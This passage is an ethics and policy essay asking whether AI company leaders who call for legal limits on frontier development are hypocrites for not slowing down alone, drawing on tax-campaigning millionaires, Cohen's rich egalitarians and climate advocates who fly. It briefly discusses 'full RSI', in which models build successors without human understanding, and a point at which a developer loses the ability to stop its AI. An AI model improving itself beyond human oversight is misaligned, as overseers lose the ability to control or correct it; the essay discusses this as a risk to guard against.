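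RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on a similar argument in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by leaving the race. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that everyone else's chances would stay at 60%. If Anthropic's departure eased the pressure on its rivals, and the extra time raised their chances above 80%, stopping would be safer.

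The people choosing these numbers also have an interest in the result. OpenAI's staff could presumably produce a similar calculation with their own company as the safe one. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this whole line of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He thinks openly nationalist calls to win the race amount to the same thing as the more thoughtful plan in which responsible companies speed ahead and then use their lead for safety work, because both rest on the idea that "we are the good guys" and so we should accelerate.

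If the leading company stopped, the world would gain at least roughly that company's lead, because the others would need that long to reach the same point. It might gain more, since Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But the leads are short. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to spend on safety. If no other company followed, the world would probably gain weeks or a few months.

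A two-month delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, so he has a reasonable case that stopping alone wouldn't solve the problem. But it isn't obviously negligible. The forecasts below suggest that the waiting period he wants Congress to impose might delay superintelligence by only about four months. Someone who thinks that delay is worth a federal law can't also say that two months is worth nothing. Amodei can still say that one company would have to give up its business to bring about the two-month delay, and that the world would lose whatever good the company was doing at the frontier.

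### Competition from China

The leaders' worry about China limits how far the United States can slow down, but it doesn't rule out slowing down. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and a company that waits six weeks uses up only a small part of it. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He adds that it has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting chip exports.

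The American law that the companies want wouldn't bind Chinese developers any more than Anthropic's private decision does. If Chinese competition would make a two-month delay by one American company futile, it's hard to see why the law should require all of them to delay. The consistent position is that American companies can safely slow down by as much as their country's lead over China, but need an international agreement to go further. Each company can still argue that its American rivals would overtake it, but it can't use China as a separate excuse for refusing small delays.

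The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, draws a more radical conclusion from the same lead. Its response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so an American slowdown alone can't be enough. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Like Irving's plan, this pause is conditional, so a developer can't answer it just by saying that permanent unilateral surrender would be foolish.

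### What restraint costs a company

Stopping development entirely would ruin a company that sells access to frontier models. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and investors expected it to keep improving its products. They can reasonably object to a long delay that rivals don't share.

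It's much less clear that short delays hurt a company. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next big training run, the company's shares rose 15.9%. One day's trading doesn't prove much, since shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. ABC News also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company can lose six weeks and still make more progress in a year than it used to.

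Anthropic might keep some of its influence even if it lost the lead. Amodei says in a footnote that his race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. The 0 in the table may be about right for a company that stops completely, but it is too low for one that only drops back. In response to the footnote, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing for the lead, pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks this is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate.

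### Agreements, antitrust and keeping promises

Antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to agree among themselves to slow down, which would otherwise be a third option besides stopping alone and waiting for Congress. Amodei noted this obstacle in September, and he is right to ask for the government's support. A legislature can remove the obstacle by exempting the companies or by imposing the limit itself.

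Antitrust law is a poor answer to the objection that developers could just stop, because it restricts agreements, and a company that delays its own model hasn't made one. It also doesn't stop rivals from jointly asking for a law, since American courts generally protect efforts to petition the government.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something in between. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each developer would individually adopt "common limits" based on measurements such as loss, another way of expressing perplexity, taken after the first stage of training. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises might cause less legal trouble than a contract, at least if each company really decided for itself.

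Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own figures in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep its promise about loss and still make its models considerably more capable.

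Promises without penalties have a poor record in AI development. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain capability threshold and the company couldn't be certain it would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company later dropped the pledge. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is what we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, so it supports the claim that voluntary restraint is fragile, but it also gives the public a reason not to rely on Anthropic's word.

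Obeying a binding rule is in the companies' interest if the penalty is large enough and violations are easy to detect, so we don't have to trust them very much. We have to trust them more if detection is poor, so a company that believed its own defence would push for inspections as hard as for the rule itself. Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators counts in its favour, as does OpenAI's promise to do the same.

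### Fourteen days and sixty days

Amodei's second essay tests this defence, because he proposed a limit for everyone and adopted a weaker one for Anthropic on the same day. His proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. His target is what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that any company allowing it would be creating a danger.

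Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies after the company trains any model that advances the frontier, and it covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen the wait over time and links the gap between the two figures to investor pressure.

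Anthropic's six-week delay moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that the company needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work on alignment, security and monitoring. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

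In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the leaders calling for restraint had said which model would arrive later because of it. These steps partly answer that complaint, since Anthropic has now identified one.

In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to about 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he considers even that estimate generous.

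Forecasters have tried to estimate the delays more carefully. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
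|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days or more | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) | 126 days (60 days' wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and his estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Still, both analyses suggest that Amodei's proposed law would fall well short of the extra year or two he says he wants. This shortfall is a bigger problem for his plan than the 14 days, because it would remain even if every company obeyed.

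Lifland thinks the delay in pre-training matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up. Using his model, he estimates that the six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is a little too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but that is partly because he is measuring what Anthropic gives up in the race. He also admits in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and will let it "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". In any case, the company says it wanted the time mainly for security and alignment, and better protection for the weights would be useful even if the next model arrived on schedule.

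Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is a sacrifice. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pre-training and be moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. A second reader replied that an insider would probably expose this. The evaluators now working at Anthropic could find out if they can see its earlier schedule, and could tell the public if they are free to publish what they find.

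Amodei asks for a 60-day wait only as a law for everyone, so the gap between 14 and 60 days isn't hypocritical in itself. Häggström understands this but objects to the position itself. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take every chance to delay it, which is a version of norm A.

The level-playing-field defence also gives Anthropic a fair reason not to adopt the full 60 days alone. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would set back the automation of AI research by about two months, which could use up most or all of a lead of a few months. Choosing 14 days over, say, 30 is harder to defend. Anthropic would have to show that a few more weeks would have set it back far more than the first two, and only the company knows enough about its lead and its research to calculate this.

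Starting with a low minimum can be reasonable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a legal minimum that would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. But her rule would cover everything a company did with a new model except safety testing, and the period would begin only when the company registered the model with an auditor. Anthropic's rule is narrower, since its staff can use the new model for other work straight away.

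Anthropic could make its position much more convincing by promising to wait 60 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did the same and outside evaluators had confirmed it. Anthropic would give up nothing if its rivals refused, and if they accepted, it would get what it says it wants without waiting for Congress. Any of the others could make the same offer first. Irving warns that conditional promises are harder for companies than they look, because someone has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the rivals have complied. A public offer to competitors might also worry antitrust lawyers, but the companies could ask the government to approve it in advance.

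## The comparison with rich people who support higher taxes

Rich people who campaign for higher taxes were called hypocrites long before AI developers were. In July 2026 about 120 British millionaires wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for a 2% tax on wealth above £10 million. *Millionaires tell new Prime Minister* (Patriotic Millionaires UK, 2026) quotes their letter: "We want you to tax us. We can afford it." Emma Reynolds, the chief secretary to the Treasury, welcomed the idea of their paying more and pointed them to the department's donation page, Burleigh (2026) reports in *120 millionaires have signed a letter begging the British government*. They wanted a tax instead, and in October White (2026), in *Millionaires are ready to pay more*, was still urging Burnham to make millionaires pay more through the Budget.

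Reynolds's reply has the same form as "they could just stop", so the campaigners' answer to it may help the AI companies.

### "Send in a check"

When the investor Warren Buffett called for higher taxes on people like himself, Senator Mitch McConnell told him to "send in a check". Buffett answered that "not enough people would do it", as NYU's *Tax Philanthropists* recounts. Voluntary gifts to the US Treasury are indeed small, totaling about $1.27 million in 2021, according to the Mises Institute (2022), a free-market think tank.

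In April 2023, a conservative economist interrupted a press conference held by the American group Patriotic Millionaires and demanded that members sign a pledge to pay a 90% tax voluntarily. They refused. The Washington Examiner's *Real patriots cut taxes, not raise them*, whose writer asked the group much the same question, describes an embarrassing silence. But the group had endorsed a 90% rate only on income above $100 million. A member who earned $5 million would owe nothing at that rate, so he could refuse the pledge and still be willing to pay what the group proposed.

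Patriotic Millionaires' *Why We Don’t Just Send a Check to the IRS* (2023) gives the members' main reason, which is that paying voluntarily "wouldn't fix anything that we want fixed". It says that even if all 250 of them gave their entire fortunes to their state and local governments, it would not be enough. The group's *Why We Don’t Just Write A Check to the IRS* says they are ready to pay more but "not willing to make that sacrifice in vain". It compares a lone donor to someone who tries to build a bridge across the town's river alone, brick by brick, when he could get the whole town to build it.

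Patriotic Millionaires' *Why we (still) won’t write voluntary checks to the IRS* adds that a few cheques would do nothing about the power of the very rich, such as Elon Musk's power to buy a social network. The group also compares taxes to traffic laws and asks what good it would do for a few drivers to stop at junctions if the country abolished stop signs. This is a poor comparison for the group's purpose. A driver who still stopped and looked would avoid some crashes, and we would blame a driver who sped through just because everybody else did.

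Emma Davis, a board member of the group's Canadian branch, did pay her government an extra $1 million in 2026, while insisting that such gifts can't solve structural problems. "Next year, I hope the government makes me," she wrote in *I’m giving the CRA an extra $1 million this year* (Davis, 2026). Her payment makes her sincerity hard to doubt. It also drew a good deal of attention to the campaign, which is awkward for her American colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that giving everything away would be a pointless publicity exercise.

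### A million taxpayers and one volunteer

Suppose a tax would take $100,000 from each of a million rich people and raise $100 billion. If the bill fails and one supporter sends in her $100,000 anyway, she loses as much as she would have under the tax but supplies only a millionth of the money. She can reasonably call these different bargains, because her $100,000 gets her a $100 billion programme only if the others pay too. She doesn't contradict herself by accepting one and refusing the other.

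The British campaigners' numbers are similar. If each of the 120 signatories had £20 million, each would owe £200,000 under their proposal, or £24 million together. The campaigners expect the tax to raise £24 billion a year, a thousand times as much.

This arithmetic explains how the volunteer can be consistent, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to give. Suppose the programme pays for operations that cost $5,000 each. The tax would pay for 20 million operations and her cheque for 20, but each of her 20 patients would benefit just as much as if everybody had paid. Her share is tiny because the programme is huge, which doesn't reduce the good her money can do. If the $100 billion were for a single bridge, her cheque alone wouldn't provide anything people could cross. The campaigners' answer is therefore strong when a goal needs some minimum effort to achieve anything, as curbing the political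 power of billionaires may, but they also use it where it is weak, for goals such as hospital care where every dollar helps.

Her consistency also depends on why she supports the tax. If she thinks the patients have a better claim to the money than she does, they still have that claim if the bill fails, so she needs some other reason to keep the money.

### Cohen's rich egalitarians

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen looked for such a reason in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich* (2000), an essay about wealthy people who believe in equality. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and knew rich party members, including a few capitalists. One of them, a big man in real estate, told Cohen from his plush office how wonderful it was to see Soviet factories running without a capitalist in sight. Paul (2023) notes in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism* that Saul Smilansky had analysed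 the general problem in *On Practicing What We Preach*, six years before Cohen's essay.

His puzzle, which he sets out most fully in the lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, concerns someone of whom three things are true:

- He believes in equality.
- He is rich, and doesn't give a relevant amount of his money away.
- He thinks his behaviour is in line with his principles.

Cohen assumes that rich egalitarians are sincere and asks how they can think their conduct needs no apology. He includes himself, since he earned well and gave away only a small fraction of his earnings. People who admit to falling short don't puzzle him, because they are just morally weak, as most people are.

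Rich people who support higher taxes could say that they merely prefer an equal society, and that this preference implies nothing about how to live in an unequal one. Cohen agrees that this is logically consistent but calls consistency "a very thin thing", because the reason for the preference is what matters. If they oppose inequality because it is unjust, they have to explain why they keep what they gained from injustice when they could give it to the victims.

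### The excuses

Some egalitarians say they hate the division between rich and poor because it destroys community, and that philanthropy can't end it. In a society of 80 million poor people and 20 million rich ones, a donor who gave everything away would only join the poor. Cohen thinks this position can be consistent only for someone who sincerely denies that injustice is part of what makes the division hateful. He finds it hard to believe that injustice plays no part. Nobody hates the division between redheads and brunettes, and he thinks people hate the one between rich and poor partly because the poor can understandably feel wronged.

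Cohen is harsher about the excuse that private giving achieves too little to matter. One rich person can transform the lives of many others, and he asks why that isn't enough. Nearly all rich egalitarians already give something, so they can't dismiss a larger gift as too small. Rescuing 20 people when five million are in dire straits makes little difference to the total, but it is still important. Cohen allows that the excuse works better for people who value equality for its own sake, since one donor can hardly make a whole society more equal, but he suspects that most egalitarians mainly want to help the badly off.

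The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a more principled defence, that equality is the state's task. He argued that a state owes its citizens equal concern because it claims the right to govern them. Private individuals claim no such right, so their duty is to show ordinary compassion for people in need and to press the state to change its policy. This would excuse the rich egalitarian if it were true, but Cohen doubts it. He argues that a government that guaranteed everyone a high minimum income and left the rest to the market wouldn't obviously be treating anybody with contempt, and that unequal shares can be unfair even among people who have no government.

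Marxists tend to say that giving leaves the unequal power of rich and poor in place. Cohen answers that the unequal incomes are unjust too, whatever causes them, and that it would be "grotesque" to refuse to help poor people because the system was the real problem. The same reply can be made to Patriotic Millionaires' point about Musk. The point shows that cheques can't do everything the group wants, but that isn't a reason to refuse to write cheques that would do some good.

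The psychological excuse comes from Thomas Nagel, who argued that it is reasonable to accept a compulsory tax yet refuse to give the same amount voluntarily, because repeated decisions to part with money strain the will too much. Cohen points out that a single standing order at the bank would make repeated decisions unnecessary. He then describes a device he designed partly with Martin Wilkinson. A voter finds a ballot paper and a standing-order form side by side. Her vote for the Equality Party counts only if it decides the election. The standing order takes effect only if the party loses, and it costs her exactly what the party would have taken in tax. Cohen considers this devastating to the excuse, because a voter who is willing to mark the ballot can't refuse the other form on the ground that signing it is harder.

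But it doesn't address Nagel's other worry, that someone who gives alone falls behind her peers. If Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father has to explain why he won't buy one for Molly. A tax would spare him this, because Johnny's father would be poorer too. Cohen thinks this excuse has "some substance". He also accepts that people who are used to wealth may suffer more from losing it than others do from never having had it. And he accepts that a rich egalitarian may sometimes do more for equality by keeping the money that gives him access to powerful people.

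He never says whether these reasons are strong enough. Nagel, who reviewed the book based on the lectures, had no answer either. Paul quotes Nagel's admission that the justifications he could think of for keeping his own money "all strike me as rationalizations".

### How much a principle demands

Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, thinks Cohen's puzzle is easier to solve if we distinguish bad, decent, good and heroic conduct instead of treating conduct as either right or wrong. Decent conduct is faithful enough to a person's principles to be permissible, though it doesn't fully honour them.

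Macleod's example is a rich socialist who lives in a reasonably democratic country. She believes in equality, in pursuing it through shared institutions, and in respecting democratic decisions that go against her. She spends some of her time and money on the cause and would willingly pay the taxes she campaigns for, but keeps most of her wealth in the meantime. Macleod calls her conduct decent. He compares her to a player who thinks the rules of a game give him an unfair advantage and supports changing them, but plays by them until the others agree to the change. If she gave nothing to the cause, she would be betraying her principles.

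Not everyone can use this defence. Macleod's rich libertarian believes that property rights are inviolable, and also knows that centuries of theft and conquest have shaped who owns what today. By his own theory, he probably holds property that belongs to others, and he can't wait for a democratic majority to fix this, because he thinks redistributive taxation is illegitimate. Waiting for everyone else is therefore a much better excuse for people who are declining to make a sacrifice than for people who, by their own principles, are violating someone's rights.

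In *What Does Egalitarianism Require?*, Schmidtz (2023) objects to the demand for total devotion. Someone who pulls a drowning child from a pond can go home afterwards, but world poverty will still be there tomorrow, so people have to set their own limits, such as an allowance for charity. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, and we could nearly always have given a bit more. Schmidtz argues that no serious theory counts "living a life" as hypocrisy. His case for having a limit is convincing, but it doesn't establish where a particular person should set it. It is also less help to a company, which has obligations to staff and investors but no children or friends to neglect.

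Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman argued in 2021 that if egalitarianism is true, rich egalitarians should give their extra wealth away. Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, replies that if it is true, rich people who reject it should do so too, just as the duty not to eat meat, if there is one, binds people who don't believe in it. He grants only that people who don't believe in a duty have a better excuse for not fulfilling it. In the same way, if the danger of AI obliges Anthropic to slow down alone, it also obliges Meta and xAI to do so, whatever their leaders have or haven't said about it.

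Declining to pay extra tax voluntarily is also different from avoiding a tax that one publicly defends. Paul's example is the investor George Soros, who joined other billionaires in calling for the United States to keep its estate tax. Paul writes that Soros has arranged a trust so that his wealth will pass to his heirs free of that tax, and that such conduct may not be excusable. Norm B requires campaigners to comply with existing taxes, but not to pay ones that don't exist.

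### How far the comparison carries

The tax campaigners' case shows that supporting a rule doesn't commit anyone to following it alone. A critic who calls Altman or Amodei a hypocrite merely because his company doesn't yet follow the limits he proposes would have to say the same of Buffett. The excuse Cohen took most seriously may be stronger for a company. Molly can manage without a new bicycle, but a developer that falls behind its rivals may lose the customers who pay for its safety research.

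The excuse that one contribution is too small to matter is much weaker for AI developers, because there are so few of them. If five taxpayers had to raise the $100 billion equally, each would owe $20 billion, a significant share of the total. But even if there were five equal developers, one that held back might reduce the danger by less than a fifth, because rivals can take over the work it gives up, whereas other rich people don't cancel out a donation by taking the money back.

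A small group can also organise itself more easily. Even Dworkin, who thought equality was the state's task, believed that rich people would have to bring it about themselves if they were magically good at coordinating. A million taxpayers need a government to coordinate them. Representatives of all five main frontier developers signed September's White House accord, so their leaders can at least meet. Antitrust law restricts what they may agree on, but if they say restraint is the group's job, they have a stronger duty than the tax campaigners to try to organise the group.

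Profit complicates the comparison too. Like AI developers, tax campaigners gain while the rule they want isn't in force. A person with £20 million keeps £200,000 for every year that Britain doesn't adopt the 2% tax. So profiting from the delay can't be enough to make someone a hypocrite. But a developer makes its money from the activity it wants the law to limit, and it may be adding to the danger by doing so, unlike a rich person who keeps her savings.

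Amodei's argument that Anthropic can influence the industry from the frontier closely resembles the excuse of the rich egalitarian who keeps his money to help the cause. Cohen thought it would be dogmatic to rule that excuse out. We can check the egalitarian's excuse by comparing how much he spends on the cause with how much he spends on himself. A developer's excuse is harder to check, because the developer can describe almost any spending on a more powerful model as necessary to keep its influence.

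## The comparison with climate advocates who fly

Climate advocates who fly resemble AI developers more closely than rich tax campaigners do, because each flight adds to the problem the advocate warns about. Critics have often singled out Al Gore, a former American vice president. In 2007, less than a day after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award, a free-market group announced that the gas and electricity bills for his Nashville mansion were more than twenty times the national average. As Gunster and colleagues (2018) recount in *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?*, Gore then refused a senator's demand that he pledge to use less energy. David Sacks made much the same demand when he challenged the AI companies to slow down without a law.

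### Is a needless drive wrong?

Before calling a climate advocate a hypocrite for flying, we need to know whether flying breaks a norm she holds. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that no defensible moral principle establishes an individual duty to cut emissions. His example is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle, purely for pleasure. If even that drive is permissible, so are commuting and flying to conferences.

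He goes through the candidate principles in turn, starting with the obvious one, which forbids causing harm. He replies that climate change would be just as bad if he had stayed at home. Under another, an act is wrong if it would be disastrous for everybody to do it. He answers that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet it isn't wrong for any particular person to have none. He grants that leaving the car in the garage may be better or more virtuous, but denies that it is a duty.

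Sinnott-Armstrong thinks our duty is to get governments to act, because they can make a difference to the climate. He concludes that it is better to enjoy Sunday drives while campaigning for a law against them than to give up driving and leave politics alone. This is norm B applied to driving. The philosopher Baylor Johnson had argued in 2003 that the only reason to avoid overusing a shared resource when others don't is to save it, so there is no reason to hold back if that won't save it.

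If they are right, an advocate who flies around the world demanding a carbon tax does nothing wrong and breaks no norm she professes. But many advocates also tell their audiences to fly less. Gore's film ended by asking viewers whether they were ready to change the way they lived, which sounds like norm A. His critics could therefore cite his own words against him, even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about driving.

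### Replies to Sinnott-Armstrong

Some philosophers reply that a single drive does cause harm, or at least that we should expect it to. Voiron and Puumala, in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, cite John Nolt's estimate that the average American's emissions cause two future people to die or suffer greatly. On that estimate, a 25-mile drive in a gas guzzler does about six person-hours of serious harm. That is like taking an afternoon from a stranger, which few of us would do for the pleasure of a drive.

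Nolt's figure is an average, and Augustin Fragnière objects that climate harm can't be divided among individuals this way. On his view, each person's emissions contribute to a great many harms along with everybody else's, and no portion of the damage is one person's doing. This is a good reason not to tell a driver that she has killed somebody, but a less convincing reason to put the expected harm from her emissions at zero, since the total harm is enormous and must come from people's emissions.

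Other philosophers think it can be wrong to take part in a harmful collective activity even if doing so makes no difference. Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. This reply matters for AI because a developer can't answer it just by pointing out that somebody else would have built the same model. Its weakness is its breadth. Almost everyone in a rich country takes part in overfishing, plastic pollution and the exploitation of workers through ordinary shopping, and they can't work out from the idea of complicity alone how much of that shopping they must give up.

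Marion Hourdequin and Trevor Hedberg appeal to integrity, the agreement between what people think morality requires and how they live. Someone who campaigns for governments to cut emissions but burns fuel carelessly at home seems only partly committed to her cause. Integrity matters more for advocates than for other people because advocates have said what they care about. But it doesn't require them to give up anything in particular, and an advocate could reasonably think constant campaigning shows more commitment than never flying.

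One can also set aside the dispute about harm and ask what the driver gains. If there is a significant moral reason not to emit and no reason of any weight to do so, then emitting is wrong. In a 2018 paper with Ewan Kingston, Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that there is some moral reason to avoid the Sunday drive, but says that not every reason amounts to a requirement. That is true when there are also good reasons to drive, such as getting to work. It is harder to accept for the Sunday drive, which Sinnott-Armstrong chose as his example because nothing important depended on it.

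This last argument is the most useful for judging advocates, because it implies that frivolous emissions are wrong without implying that all emissions are. A climate scientist who flies to another continent to brief its legislators has a serious reason for the trip. If she takes a private jet when an ordinary flight would do, most of the emissions are frivolous, even though the trip isn't. We therefore learn little from the fact that an advocate flies until we know which flights her work required.

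### Preaching a duty one doesn't believe in

Voiron and Puumala take no position on whether Sinnott-Armstrong is right that individual emissions make no difference. They think the belief is harmful either way, because people who hold it make no effort to emit less. Together, those people's cuts would matter. The average French citizen was responsible for 10.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2017, and the world average needs to fall to about 2 tonnes by 2050. Changes such as eating plants instead of meat, driving less and renovating houses could together cut the French figure by 2.8 tonnes.

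This puts an act consequentialist, who judges each act by its results, in an odd position. She may think her own emissions are harmless but that saying so in public would do harm. Voiron and Puumala borrow a solution from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it could sometimes be right to keep one's real moral principles secret. The consequentialist could preach that people have a duty to cut their emissions regardless of the effect, without believing it herself. She could also exaggerate how bad each person's contribution is, or just not contradict people who believe in such duties.

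Voiron and Puumala admit that the argument could allow someone to publicly urge everyone to emit less and then secretly fly to a distant island for a holiday. They concede that this may seem hypocritical, but say that they do not mainly have secret acts in mind. They also rule out lying about the facts of climate change, and doubt that researchers should ever use the method in their research, since discovery would damage trust in science.

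A common objection is that people should be able to know and examine the principles that others want them to live by. Voiron and Puumala reply that this kind of persuasion coerces nobody, and that the public can approve of a secret practice in general, as it does with intelligence agencies. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because citizens know that their intelligence agencies keep secrets, while people listening to a climate advocate preach about flying assume that the advocate believes it.

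If hypocrisy is pretence, the secret holidaymaker is a hypocrite even if her flight harms nobody and is consistent with her own theory. So an advocate can't clear herself just by showing that her conduct is harmless. She could avoid the charge by saying openly that her flights make no difference and that only a law would help, but then she would be spreading the belief that Voiron and Puumala want to discourage.

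AI leaders face a similar choice. When Amodei or Altman explains that one company can't usefully slow down alone, he is open about norm B, but he also gives every other developer a reason not to slow down. If he told everyone that racing was wrong while privately thinking that his own company's racing was fine, he might encourage more restraint, but he would be a hypocrite. The open statement is better, partly because there are so few frontier developers that each would probably see through the pretence.

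### The charge in newspapers and on Twitter

Gunster and colleagues studied how newspapers use the charge of hypocrisy. They searched twelve large papers in Canada, Australia, Britain and the United States for items published between January 2005 and August 2015 that explicitly linked climate change with hypocrisy, and found 892. To their surprise, writers used the charge more often to argue for stronger climate action than against it. They distinguish four types of the charge.

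| Type of charge | Whom it targets | What the critic concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lifestyle outrage | Prominent advocates | Climate policy is a sacrifice that elites demand of others | Prince Charles took a helicopter to a sporting event |
| Institutional cynicism | Governments and companies | They will never do much, whatever they promise | A *Washington Post* columnist wrote that politicians were only pretending to save the planet |
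| Institutional call to action | Governments and public bodies | They have a real choice and should act differently | Greenpeace attacked British plans for a third runway at Heathrow |
| Reflexive | The speakers themselves and people like them | Admit the gap and work for political change | A climate protester admitted flying home to Canada to see her family |

Opponents of climate action mostly express lifestyle outrage or institutional cynicism, and supporters mostly use the other two. Stories of lifestyle outrage follow a formula in which the writer makes the advocate's message sound like a sermon about personal behaviour, even if she mainly wants new laws, and then describes her conduct as a luxury she freely chose. Advocates can hardly win because, as the author Mark Lynas observed, activists who do give up flying look "prim and obsessive" and out of touch with ordinary people.

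People who accuse AI companies of hypocrisy also draw opposite conclusions from the same conduct. Sacks takes continued racing as a sign of bad faith, while Häggström takes it as a reason for the companies to slow down much more. An executive who shows that he is sincere answers Sacks but not Häggström, who can accept this and still think the company should stop.

Goodwin (2020), in *Should Climate Scientists Fly?*, examines how the argument works, using tweets, blog posts and Twitter conversations from 2010 to 2020. Scientists were minor targets compared with politicians and celebrities. Only 654 of about 200,000 negative tweets mentioned scientists. Sceptics who attacked scientists almost never quoted them, and instead described them as preaching or screaming.

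She finds two main ways that sceptics argue from a scientist's flight that there is no climate emergency. Some reason that people who believed in an emergency wouldn't fly, so scientists must not believe in one and must be claiming it for grants or as part of a hoax. Others allow that scientists may be sincere but call them arrogant, or say that they exempt themselves from rules they want for everybody else. Both groups conclude that scientists aren't credible and that nobody needs to worry.

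Both routes have weak steps. A scientist can believe in the emergency and think, like Sinnott-Armstrong, that her own trip has no effect on it. Even if every climate scientist were a hypocrite about flying, anyone could still read the temperature records. Critics of AI companies make the same weak inference when they conclude that the danger is imaginary because a company trains another model. But the companies' credibility matters more than the scientists', because much of the evidence about the most powerful models is inside the companies.

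Some climate scientists have accepted part of the criticism. Goodwin describes how they argued in detail that they would be more effective in the controversy if they flew less. Beck (2023) likewise warns against dismissing the charge as a tactic of people who want to delay climate action, because it has long recurred in the wider debate.

### Experiments on advocates' carbon footprints

Researchers can test whether flying less would make scientists more persuasive. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk advising people to use less energy. In one version, a listener asks whether he flew across the country to give it, and he says he regularly flies to lectures and conferences all over the world. In others, he has a large house that wastes energy. According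 to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), participants minded the flying less than the house. Buying carbon offsets improved their opinion of him but didn't fully restore it.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the comparison of houses with 3,646 participants. This time the researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Attari and her colleagues chose home energy because it had produced the largest effects and because many people excuse flying as part of a researcher's job.

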